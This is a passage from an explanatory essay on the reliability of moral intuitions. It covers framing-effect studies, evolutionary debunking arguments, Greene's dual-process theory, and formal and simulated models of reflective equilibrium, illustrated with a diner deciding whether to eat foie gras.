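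If *a* percent of people approve under one wording and *b* percent under the other, the share who would change their answer with the wording is at least the difference between *a* and *b*, and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 200 − (*a* + *b*). That share is between 22 and 46 percent for Nick's lie, and between 21 and 69 percent for the pairs in which people rated the push and the switch.

Most people who change their judgment probably change it in the direction the wording or order pushes them, which would put the true share near the minimum. To measure it, experimenters have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and they thought their results strengthened the case that moral judgments are unreliable.

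Even if the 80 percent figure is correct, it measures stability rather than truth. If a fifth of people reverse their answers, the truth ratio could be as high as 0.9, which is higher than Demaree-Cotton's figure suggests, or far lower if the people who answer consistently are wrong both times.

Jane also meets more than one influence at a time. She might hear about foie gras from a friend who describes the goose's suffering, just after a conversation about famine. Suppose five such influences each had a 20 percent chance of determining her answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry and replies that nobody had studied how several framing effects combine. The effects may well not be independent. A fifth of people might be easily swayed by everything and the rest by almost nothing, although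 she doubts that the division is so clean.

How much instability matters depends partly on what Jane wants to use her intuitions for. Killoren asks only whether they are better than tossing a coin. If Jane knew that a coin landed heads 50.1 percent of the time, she wouldn't be justified in believing that the next toss would be heads, but it would make sense for her to bet on heads. Similarly, an intuition could be too shaky to justify a belief about geese and still be worth following when she has to order dinner and has no better guide.

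### The pooled evidence

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) is the largest survey of the evidence on wording. It pools 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options by either their good outcomes or their bad ones. In experiments that gave each wording to a separate group, the average effect size (*d*) was 0.50. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided overall, that means roughly 60 percent would approve under one wording and 40 percent under the other.

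That average is probably too high. Few of the smaller studies found weak effects, and many results lay almost exactly at the threshold for statistical significance. This suggests that journals had rejected weak results, or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they crossed the threshold. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for the missing results, *d* fell to 0.22, or roughly 54 percent against 46 on the same yes-or-no question. They still concluded that moral judgments are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton had suggested, and they criticised her for treating a difference between groups as the chance that a given person's judgment depends on the wording.

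Of the about 243 effects they pooled, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton had left out studies, including Tversky and Kahneman's, that asked people which course of action they would choose but not which was morally right, because preferring a programme and judging it morally better may involve different processes. The 25 effects from scenarios in which nobody's life was at risk averaged 0.43, not significantly different from the 0.51 for scenarios about life and death. This is some evidence that the effect is more general, but 25 effects is a small sample to represent all other moral questions.

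The evidence for some other influences on moral judgment has held up much worse. In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read the word "often", then had them read about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third judged him morally suspect, and one wrote that he just seemed "up to something". *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews this experiment and others that used bad smells, disgusting films or hand-washing. It finds strong signs of publication bias and several failed replications, and concludes that the evidence did not support an effect. Jane therefore has more reason to worry about how people describe the goose than about how the restaurant smells.

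### Which intuitions change most

Intuitions about the footbridge are among the most stable that researchers have tested. In a small study by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94 percent of people found it acceptable to turn the trolley when they saw that case first, but only 78 percent did when they saw it after the footbridge. Order made little difference to judgments about pushing the man, where the figures were 46 and 48 percent. Demaree-Cotton says order does not affect judgments about the footbridge, but the larger 2015 study did find the small shift from 5.5 to 5.2. This is awkward for Greene and Singer, because the judgment they wanted people to distrust is more stable than the one they defended. They could answer that people are consistently wrong about pushing.

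Opinions about clearer cases are probably even more stable. In research outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people already hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. Most moral experiments use strange, deliberately difficult dilemmas, so Demaree-Cotton expects them to show unusually large effects. The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording or context could shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. Demaree-Cotton notes that researchers have not yet confirmed that everyday moral beliefs are this stable, but it would be very surprising if Shafer-Landau were wrong about his own.

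This is of limited help to Jane. She already knows that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun, and she is consulting her intuitions about geese because she is unsure. If weakly held opinions about difficult cases are the easiest to sway, her intuitions are least stable on the questions she most needs them for. This would be true even if moral intuitions were very stable on average, because the average includes the ones nobody would question.

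She can at least test herself by describing the same choice in two ways. She could ask one day whether she should order the risotto to spare a goose, and on another day whether she may order foie gras if it means that a farmer force-feeds one. If her answers conflict, she has a reason to doubt both. She would do better to leave time between the questions than to imagine the second description right after the first, because the philosophers who were told to consider other descriptions were still swayed by the one they read.

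If a person's answers agree across different orders and wordings, she has one less reason to doubt them, but they could still be wrong. Ellen's uncle, for example, could have the same intuition about slavery every time. Introspection won't settle whether her intuitions are right either. Killoren observes that whatever mechanism produces a person's intuitions, its results will seem plausible to her, so it will seem to work well whether or not it leads her to the truth.

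Sinnott-Armstrong would tell Jane to look for independent confirmation. If Huemer is right that all moral arguments start from something that seems true, that confirmation will depend on other intuitions. She could check whether firmer intuitions, such as the one about kicking dogs, support her intuition about geese. But intuitions that share a source, such as her upbringing or the evolution of her species, can support one another and all be mistaken.

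## Do the evolutionary and psychological origins of moral beliefs discredit them?

Most people believe that parents should look after their children and that killing a person is far worse than killing a goose. Biologists can explain why these beliefs are common without saying whether they are true. Ancestors who cared for their children and put people before other animals probably left more descendants. A debunking argument uses such an explanation to conclude that a belief loses support, because its causes are unconnected with its truth. Some philosophers have used these arguments against all moral beliefs, and others against only a few.

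### A dilemma for realists

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argued that moral realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution and moral truth are related. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across times and cultures, people tend to value their own survival, favour their relatives and help those who have helped them, all of which would have helped their ancestors reproduce. In principle they could value anything, and could even think that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

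Street thinks that people inherit simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than finished moral judgments. Selection acted on these tendencies, which later influenced the judgments people made. If humans had evolved to live more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not have blamed the men for it.

She describes this history as speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses that she and another debunker, Richard Joyce, rely on, and finds it unlikely that a better one is available. But if culture shaped people's values more than selection did, a debunker could ask much the same questions about culture.

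A realist who accepts the premise has to say whether selection was related to the moral truth. If it was unrelated, Street thinks relying on evolved values is like setting off for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Most moral beliefs would then probably be mistaken.

The realist might reply that people can correct for evolution's influence, because they have reflected on their values for thousands of years and given some of them up. Some would add that moral views have converged over time. Street answers that people can test a moral judgment only against their other moral judgments and the non-moral facts. If most of those judgments are mistaken, the test is unreliable. When Jane checked her view of geese against her certainty about kicking dogs, she may have been checking one product of evolution against another.

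The realist can instead say that selection favoured true moral beliefs. On this view, ancestors who grasped moral truths did better because they grasped them, as an animal does better if it notices predators. Street finds this more plausible than a lucky coincidence, but she thinks it is a poor scientific explanation. The belief that people should help those who have helped them, for example, would have benefited our ancestors by getting them to return favours, whether or not it was true.

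Street's explanation is simpler because it needs no moral facts. It is also clearer, because an animal that fails to notice a predator can be eaten, but realists haven't said how failing to notice a moral fact would harm anyone. Her explanation also covers attitudes that many people now reject, such as caring less about outsiders, which could have directed people's help towards relatives and those likely to return it. A realist can hardly say that this attitude evolved because outsiders really do matter less. This should make Jane uneasy, because Street gives the same kind of explanation for the belief that killing humans is more serious than killing other animals.

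Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that the three main objections to the idea that natural selection tracked moral truth all fail. The idea is more plausible if moral facts are natural facts. If wrongness were the same thing as damage to cooperation, for example, it would be easy to see why selection would favor noticing it. Street thinks this only postpones the difficulty, because the realist would still have to explain how creatures whose values came from selection came to be right about which natural facts are the moral ones.

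She concludes that people should give up realism rather than their moral beliefs. If moral truth depends on what people value, as constructivists think, then selection influenced the truth by influencing their values, and there is no coincidence to explain.

### Are the beliefs themselves unjustified?

Joyce argues against the beliefs themselves. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learned that his belief came from such a pill should stop relying on it, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce thinks evolution has left people in a similar position, because the evolutionary explanation of why they make moral judgments doesn't assume that any of those judgments are true. According to *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes, he first concludes that moral judgments are unjustified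 and then, using additional considerations, that they are probably false. He needs these considerations because a belief that came from a pill may still be true.

Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, agrees with Joyce that the natural target of these arguments is moral beliefs rather than moral realism. If Jane learned that the man who had told her about a new species of bird was a pathological liar, she would stop believing that the species exists rather than conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. Street could answer that Jane has much better reason to keep her moral beliefs than to keep believing in the species. Someone more confident that cruelty is wrong than that realism is true should give up realism first.

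Joyce does not want his argument against moral beliefs to undermine arithmetic too. He says that nobody can explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that the belief is true. Clarke-Doane disagrees. Someone hiding in the bushes with one lion on each side may walk out and get eaten if she thinks that one and one make zero. To explain her mistake, a biologist needs the logical fact that one lion on each side makes two lions, but no facts about numbers themselves. If Clarke-Doane is right, an argument that undermines moral beliefs also undermines arithmetic, and Joyce assumes that any argument with that result must be wrong.

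In *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, Sinclair objects to another step, the claim in Joyce's more recent argument that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could explain the processes behind moral judgment. Sinclair argues that debunking arguments have no force against a range of plausible views about what moral truth is. For instance, someone who thinks moral facts are facts about cooperation already has the beginnings of the account Joyce says is missing.

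### What may a realist assume?

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) proposes that moral beliefs match independent moral truths without either producing the other, much as two clocks agree because the same person set both. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of those beliefs will be true, because acting on them promotes something good. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation.

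One third-factor reply depends on the claim that survival is good, which people would have come to believe whether or not it was true. Street calls such replies question-begging. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) tries to avoid this problem by arguing that if a certain normative claim is true, realists can say that selection was unrelated to moral truth, and if it is false, they can say that selection was related to it. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (Klenk, 2017) argues that Andrew Moon's defence of third-factor replies works only on an externalist view of reasons for doubt. On this view, roughly, whether such a reason undermines a belief can depend on facts the believer can't recognise.

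Even if Jane is allowed to assume that survival is good, that assumption won't help her much. Prejudice against outsiders may have helped people survive too, so she can't infer that a belief is true just because it was useful. Enoch's explanation would show that evolved moral beliefs are better than random guesses, but not which of them to trust.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova asks what people may take for granted when they judge their own reliability. A debunker might demand that people defend their moral beliefs without relying on any of them. They can't, but they also can't defend their trust in their senses without relying on their senses. A standard that strict would leave nobody justified in believing anything, including the theory of evolution.

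Vavova concludes that the debunker must give Jane a positive reason to think she is mistaken. Saying that selection favours useful beliefs over true ones isn't enough, because Jane can't tell that useful moral beliefs differ from true ones unless she has some idea which are true. People think that suspicion of those who look different is useful but wrong partly because they already believe that racial discrimination is wrong. If Jane sets aside all her moral beliefs, for all she knows morality consists of whatever helps people reproduce. If she may keep some, such as the belief that pain is bad, she can use them to argue that evolution got a good deal right.

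A debunker could object that people sometimes need no moral premise to see that their moral beliefs are unreliable. Suppose a hypnotist gave Jane all her moral beliefs by picking one code at random from a thousand incompatible ones. At most one of the thousand can be entirely correct, so hers almost certainly isn't. This is a good reply to the claim that wholesale debunking is impossible. But Jane knows that her code was chosen at random, whereas natural selection favoured values that promote survival and reproduction. How close those values are to the truth depends on how much survival and reproduction matter, which is a moral question.

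Vavova's rule of thumb is that the more beliefs a debunking argument tries to discredit, the weaker it is, because it leaves people with fewer beliefs to judge it by. For example, she cites studies in which people preferred a CV with a stereotypically white name to an identical one with a stereotypically black name. An employer who reads these studies has good reason to doubt his own choices, because he still believes that a candidate's race is irrelevant.

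### Could people easily have believed something else?

Philosophers call a belief *safe* if the person could not easily have had a false belief instead. Clarke-Doane argues that the evolutionary story gives no reason to think that basic moral beliefs are unsafe. Most philosophers hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. If so, people could easily have been wrong only if they could easily have believed something else. But if selection made it almost inevitable that people would value their children, as some debunkers suggest, they could not easily have believed anything else, so their belief is safe provided that it is true.

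A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. The philosopher Michael Ruse wrote that people would think and act the same way whether or not there was an objective morality, which implies that moral beliefs are not sensitive. Clarke-Doane replies that ordinary beliefs are not sensitive either. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair failed to make up a chair, people would still believe they were sitting on one, and nobody thinks this is a reason to doubt that the chair exists.

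These points protect moral beliefs only if information about a belief's origins cannot undermine it without casting doubt on its safety or sensitivity. Clarke-Doane calls this principle Modal Security and grants that it may not be true. Suppose Jane discovers that a machine, which never checked whether a certain long number is prime, was bound to make her believe that it is. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, so she could not easily have been wrong, but she should still stop believing that it is prime.

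In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) adopt a stricter definition that could handle this case. Following Timothy Williamson, they count a belief as safe only if the person also avoids false beliefs in similar cases. The machine could easily have given Jane a false belief about another number, so her belief about this one isn't safe.

But the stricter definition makes the evolutionary story more threatening. Perhaps the same tendency to favour one's own group leads people to believe both that they owe more to their own children and that foreigners matter less. If the belief about foreigners is false, the belief about children may not be safe either, depending on how similar the two cases are.

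Jane's intuition about geese could fail even the looser test. If a different wording of the question would have changed her answer, she could easily have believed the opposite. She can find that out without knowing anything about evolution.

### Greene's two processes

Greene and Singer want to discredit only some moral beliefs. They rely on Greene's dual-process theory, which extends his account of the trolley cases to moral judgment in general. Greene thinks a fast, emotional process typically produces deontological judgments, such as that an act is wrong despite its benefits, while a slower, deliberate process typically produces utilitarian judgments, such as that it is better to save more lives.

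Besides brain scans, the evidence includes a 2008 experiment, described in a page of lecture notes titled *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*. Greene and colleagues gave people a second mental task while they judged dilemmas. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other ones, as Greene would expect if utilitarian judgments take more effort. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that damage to the prefrontal cortex increased utilitarian judgments. That fits the theory if the damage had weakened the patients' emotional responses, but it doesn't show that their judgments had improved.

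Later studies cast doubt on the idea that fast thinking is deontological and slow thinking utilitarian. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon (2014) found that people under time pressure gave fewer utilitarian answers when killing would save relatively few lives, but not when it would save the most. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer quickly while remembering a pattern, and then again with time to think. Most of those who ended up with the utilitarian answer had already given it the first time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people told to think harder were less likely than others to rate the push and the switch the same, although a utilitarian would see no important difference between them.

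Trolley dilemmas are also a crude measure of what people are thinking. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) point out that an answer isn't utilitarian unless it is sensitive to consequences. Someone who would push the stranger may care a great deal about the five lives, care little about the rule against killing, or just be readier than most people to act. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* accepts that there are at least two processes and treats Greene's claims about emotion and utilitarianism as optional additions. Victor Kumar, for example, also proposes two types of process, but he thinks the fast type produces moral emotions and the slow type moral beliefs.

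### Does the argument spare utilitarianism?

Greene and Singer add an evolutionary explanation. People have been able to kill one another at close quarters for a very long time, so selection could have given them an aversion to it, but levers and trolleys are too recent for that. Singer thinks it can't matter morally whether a killer uses an ancient method or a modern one, so people should distrust their refusal to push. Greene thinks people neglect starving children far away because their ancestors could never interact with anyone so distant.

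Vavova objects that the evolutionary explanation adds nothing to the argument, much as Berker did about the brain scans. Someone who believes that the method of killing matters won't change her mind on learning that she cares about it because of natural selection. And if evolutionary explanations did discredit beliefs, they might discredit utilitarian ones too. Vavova quotes Guy Kahane's 2011 argument that if selection produced an altruism limited to some people, the wider altruism people reach by reasoning from it is also suspect.

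In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended altruism that extends to strangers. They relied on a principle from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. They argued that natural selection would hardly have favoured people who gave strangers as much weight as their own children, so it couldn't explain why anyone accepts this principle, and they concluded that people grasp it through reason. Selection does explain why people favour themselves and their families, and they thought this explanation undermined those attitudes.

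Their defence answers Kahane's 2011 argument fairly well, since mathematicians have extended arithmetic far beyond anything their ancestors needed, and that doesn't make their results suspect. Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) makes a stronger argument. The principle requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. Utilitarians fill the gap with the belief that suffering is bad, and natural selection explains that belief very well, because animals that didn't mind injury would have died young. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, utilitarians lose this one and have nothing left to count. If they can defend it despite its origin, other people can try to defend their special duties to their children in the same way.

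A utilitarian could look for a defence that works only for beliefs about suffering. Perhaps people learn that their own pain is bad through phenomenal introspection, as in the case Sinhababu considers, while the belief in special duties to children comes from a less reliable process. That would answer Kahane, but the doubts about whether people can notice that pleasure is good apply to the badness of pain too. Street also rejects a realist account of why pain is bad.

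Jane faces the same difficulty at dinner. Natural selection could explain why she thinks people matter more than geese, but it could also explain why she thinks pain is bad and why she feels sympathy for a helpless animal. She can't decide what to order by giving up every belief that has an evolutionary explanation, because she would lose her reasons on both sides.

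## Does reflective equilibrium lead people to the same conclusions?

Jane can't discard every belief with a doubtful history, but she can find out which of her beliefs fit together. Philosophers usually do this by seeking reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

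If the method often leads careful people to contradict one another, it can't have a high truth ratio, at least if moral truth is the same for everyone.

### Rawls's method

Rawls starts from considered judgments, so he would let Jane drop any judgment she has little confidence in, probably including her view about geese. She would keep firmer ones, such as that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who sees some appeal in equality but isn't confident about it. If he drops the judgments he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

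Jane then looks for principles that account for the remaining judgments, and revises the principles and judgments until they agree. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she stays close to her initial judgments and only corrects minor irregularities. Rawls preferred *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which she considers every principle she might plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may give up any judgment. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this task, and compared his own theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals.

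Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added an independence constraint. Suppose Jane's judgments about dogs, cats and horses fit two principles equally well: that it is wrong to hurt anything that feels pain, and that it is wrong to hurt mammals. Either principle might reflect an accident of which animals she considered. A background theory about why pain matters could help her choose. But Daniels would count its support only if she had some reason to accept the theory besides those judgments, since otherwise she would be using them twice. A theory she had reached by thinking about how doctors should treat patients would pass this test. Michael DePaul replied that she could also detect an accidental pattern by considering more cases, such as a bird with a broken wing.

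### Starting from unreasonable judgments

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath discuss the judgment that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment don't exclude it, because they concern the circumstances in which people judge, not what they conclude. Someone who held this judgment calmly and confidently could bring his other beliefs into line with it and reach equilibrium. His beliefs would be coherent, but it is hard to accept that they would be justified.

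T. M. Scanlon replied that the justification comes from examining and perhaps changing one's judgments, not from the judgments one starts with. This is a better defence of the wide version, because a person who considers every argument against random killing has many chances to change his mind, though he still might not. Carl Knight compares him to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable findings despite following scientific procedure. People don't usually hold such cases against science. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because observations can contradict a creationist's predictions whatever he believes, whereas the believer in random killing tests his principles only against judgments he already accepts or can be persuaded to accept.

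Scanlon also says that searching conscientiously for equilibrium does not guarantee that someone is justified in accepting the result. Defenders of the method therefore don't have to endorse random killing, but justification must then depend partly on something besides reaching equilibrium.

Kelly and McGrath propose that people start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. Most defenders of the method reject this because it settles what counts as justified before reflection begins. The proposal also wouldn't help Jane much, since she would need some other way to tell which of her judgments were justified.

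In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), Tristram McPherson objects that the method can take in disputes about how to do ethics without settling them. If Singer tells Jane to distrust her evolved emotional reactions, she can add his argument to her considerations and keep using the method as before. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Beisbart and Brun answer a similar objection by comparing the method with reliabilism. Reliabilists leave others to discover which processes are reliable. Likewise, Jane would take her account of when to trust intuitions from psychology and epistemology, and use it as a background theory.

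That is a fair defence of the method as a general theory of justification, but it means that Jane can screen out bad judgments through reflection only as well as her background theories allow. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment suggests that knowing that wording sways people may not even help her resist it.

### A formal model

Critics and defenders had argued for decades about whether the method brings people together, mostly without specifying its steps. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into rules that a computer can follow. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences, with their negations and the valid arguments that connect them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as her principles. Three measures, each with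 a maximum of 1, are used to score the combination:

- **Account (A)** is how well the theory's implications match her commitments. It equals 1 − (*d*/*n*)², where *n* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. She adds 1 to *d* for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which she has taken no position.
- **Systematicity (S)** is how much the theory implies with how few principles. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
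- **Faithfulness (F)** is how well she has kept her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (*r*/*n*)², where *r* is the number she has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The overall score is Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F, where the three weights add up to 1. The computer first picks the theory with the highest Z for the person's current commitments, then the commitments with the highest Z for that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change, breaking ties at random. The person is in *full equilibrium* if no other pair of theory and commitments has a higher Z and her theory implies exactly the sentences she accepts.

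Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

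Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. The person starts out accepting the first three, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The computer chooses sentence 4 as her theory and then changes her commitments to match, so she gives up her judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley. As an illustration, these are the scores for that result and three alternatives, calculated from the formulas above:

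| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 4 | 1, not 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, not 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

Once she has adopted sentence 4 as both a principle and a commitment, keeping her judgment about the bystander lowers Z by 0.034, because her theory contradicts it. Giving up that judgment lowers Z by only 0.006, because faithfulness has so little weight.

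Her three initial judgments didn't contradict one another, so she could have kept them all, as in the last row, but she would have needed three principles instead of one. She gave up a judgment that most people share to get a simpler theory. That is an improvement only if simple moral theories are more likely to be true or better for some other reason.

The result also depends on the weights. If they were 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 instead, keeping all three judgments would score 0.988 and giving one up would score 0.975. Two people could therefore start with the same judgments, know the same arguments and reach opposite conclusions about the bystander because one cares more about simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, depend on the topic or are up to each person.

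Any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little it implies. With the original weights, someone who kept only sentence 1, as her whole theory and her only commitment, would score 0.975. She would score less if she kept all three judgments as separate principles, even though she would then still have a view about trolleys. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) acknowledge shortcomings in this measure and examine alternatives in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*.

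The same formulas reproduce Kelly and McGrath's objection. Suppose someone starts with the principle that killing at random is required and accepts everything it implies. A, S and F are then all 1, so Z is also 1. He can't improve on his starting point, and he scores higher than the person who gave up a judgment about trolleys.

### Simulating disagreement

To test whether people with different starting points would come to agree, Freivogel had a computer generate 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences with no content. For each set, he generated two random lists of initial commitments to represent two people thinking about the same topic. This gave him 26,000 setups, all with the weights from the trolley example.

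In 13,621 of these setups, the person could reach at least one full equilibrium. Freivogel left out the others because he thinks critics can't blame the method for results that don't meet its own standard. He had also chosen the weights because they often led to full equilibria. Real people don't benefit from such selection, and Jane might never know whether another combination of principles and judgments would have suited her better.

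Of the 13,621 setups, 10,440 led to a unique equilibrium. In the other 3,181, the outcome depended on how the computer broke a tie, so the same person could have reflected equally well and ended up with different views. In 2,444 pairs, both people had a unique equilibrium, and they reached the same one in 648, or 27 percent.

Because complete agreement is a demanding standard, Freivogel also checked whether the two people's commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could accept them all without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people could reach full equilibrium, 7 percent were compatible at the start and 31 percent at the end. Reflection also made 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In the 69 percent that were incompatible at the end, at least one of the two people must have accepted something false, assuming the arguments were valid.

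The rise from 7 to 31 percent probably overstates how far people moved towards each other. Freivogel counted a pair as incompatible at the start if either person's own commitments were inconsistent, as random commitments often are. Everyone in full equilibrium is consistent, so some pairs may have become compatible just because each person had removed her own contradictions. The average similarity between the two people's commitments rose less, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

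Freivogel suspects that systematicity produces much of the agreement, because it limits everyone to a few simple theories. His other runs support this. When he lowered the weight of systematicity to 0.10 and raised the weight of faithfulness to 0.44, average similarity rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

Some critics fear that people can use reflective equilibrium to justify anything. Freivogel tested this with 30 sets of arguments about seven sentences, trying all 2,186 starting positions that weren't empty and didn't include both a sentence and its negation. In a typical set, 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different positions (both figures are medians). But in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in at least one final position, and so did its negation. So if we knew only that someone had reached equilibrium, we couldn't tell whether they thought, for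 example, that eating geese was wrong. When Freivogel looked at single starting positions, the final positions varied this much in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

We can't infer from these percentages how often real people would agree. Freivogel's pairs shared the same arguments and gave the same weight to simplicity, which real people often don't. But the pairs' initial judgments were random, whereas nearly everyone agrees that kicking a dog for fun is wrong. Realistic topics are also much larger than seven sentences. One philosopher's attempt to justify a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements, and Freivogel expects such a topic to have many more ties. After testing the original model and three variants, Freivogel and Cacean found that the results depended heavily on the number of sentences and the weights, and drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform.

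### Diverging from the same starting point

Kelly and McGrath suggested that people might fail to agree because they start from different judgments. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found that people can diverge even from the same starting point. In their model, cases arrive one at a time, as when a philosopher thinks of a new thought experiment. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. When an intuition about a new case conflicts with the rule, a person can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision.

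Suppose Jane and her neighbour both take foie gras as their central case of a wrong meal. They record four features of each meal: the animal suffered, someone killed it, the diner had something else to eat, and the animal was a mammal. Foie gras has the first three. They count a meal as wrong if it differs from foie gras in at most one feature.

They then consider a lamb that a farmer killed painlessly for a diner who had something else to eat. This case differs from foie gras in two features, so their rule permits it, but both have the intuition that it is wrong. Each of them changes one feature of the rule's central case, the smallest change that makes the rule condemn the lamb. Jane's central case becomes a mammal that suffered, and her neighbour's becomes a bird that died painlessly. Both rules still condemn foie gras. But when they consider a starving person who kills and eats a pig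 that suffered, Jane's rule condemns it and her neighbour's permits it, even though they started with the same rule, had the same intuition about the lamb and made equally small changes.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people judging cases with five features. Excluding rules that accepted every case or rejected every case, there were 128 possible rules, so two people choosing at random would pick the same one less than 1 percent of the time. When the ten started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. When they started with the same rule, they reached fewer, but often still more than one. The more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule was another chance to choose differently.

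People who usually changed their tolerance diverged less than people who usually changed the central case, mainly because they had fewer options, but some of them became so strict that they could no longer accept any case. The groups agreed most when everyone had the same starting rule, way of resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. The two philosophers think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common. Even sharing a rule, a set of intuitions and an order of cases did not guarantee agreement.

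### Why the models disagree

These results look worse for reflective equilibrium than Freivogel's, partly because the studies measured different things. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mostly measured how many different equilibria a group reached, so two people who disagreed about a single case counted as failing to agree. Freivogel's pairs didn't do well by that standard either, since only about a quarter of those with unique results agreed completely. His more encouraging results came from measuring compatibility and similarity.

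The people in the two models also reason differently. In the model that Freivogel used, they can see every sentence from the beginning and revise any commitment at any stage. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, they never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so an early choice limits all their later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this simplification to ensure that everyone would reach an equilibrium, and argued that real people wouldn't agree more than their idealized ones. But real people might agree more, because they can go back and correct an early mistake. Jane's neighbour, for example, could decide after thinking about the pig that he had been wrong to make painless death his central case.

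The simulated people in Freivogel's study also all prefer simple theories, which helps bring them to agreement, while nobody in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model has such a preference. Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against ranking their model against the one by Beisbart and colleagues, because the two represent different versions of the process. Freivogel's simulations probably better describe someone who works out a whole moral theory, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model someone who forms her views one case at a time.

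Neither model tests whether reflection leads to true beliefs. Freivogel's sentences have no content, so nothing makes them true or false, and the intuitions in the other model are just labels on lists of features. A group of people might agree because they all prefer simple theories. They would then agree whether or not morality is simple, and if it is complicated, that preference could lead them all to the same mistake.

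A programmer could mark some sentences in such a model as true and give the simulated people initial judgments, a certain share of them true. She could then check whether reflection raised that share. The result would depend on how accurate she assumed the initial judgments were and how simple she made the moral truth, and philosophers disagree about both.

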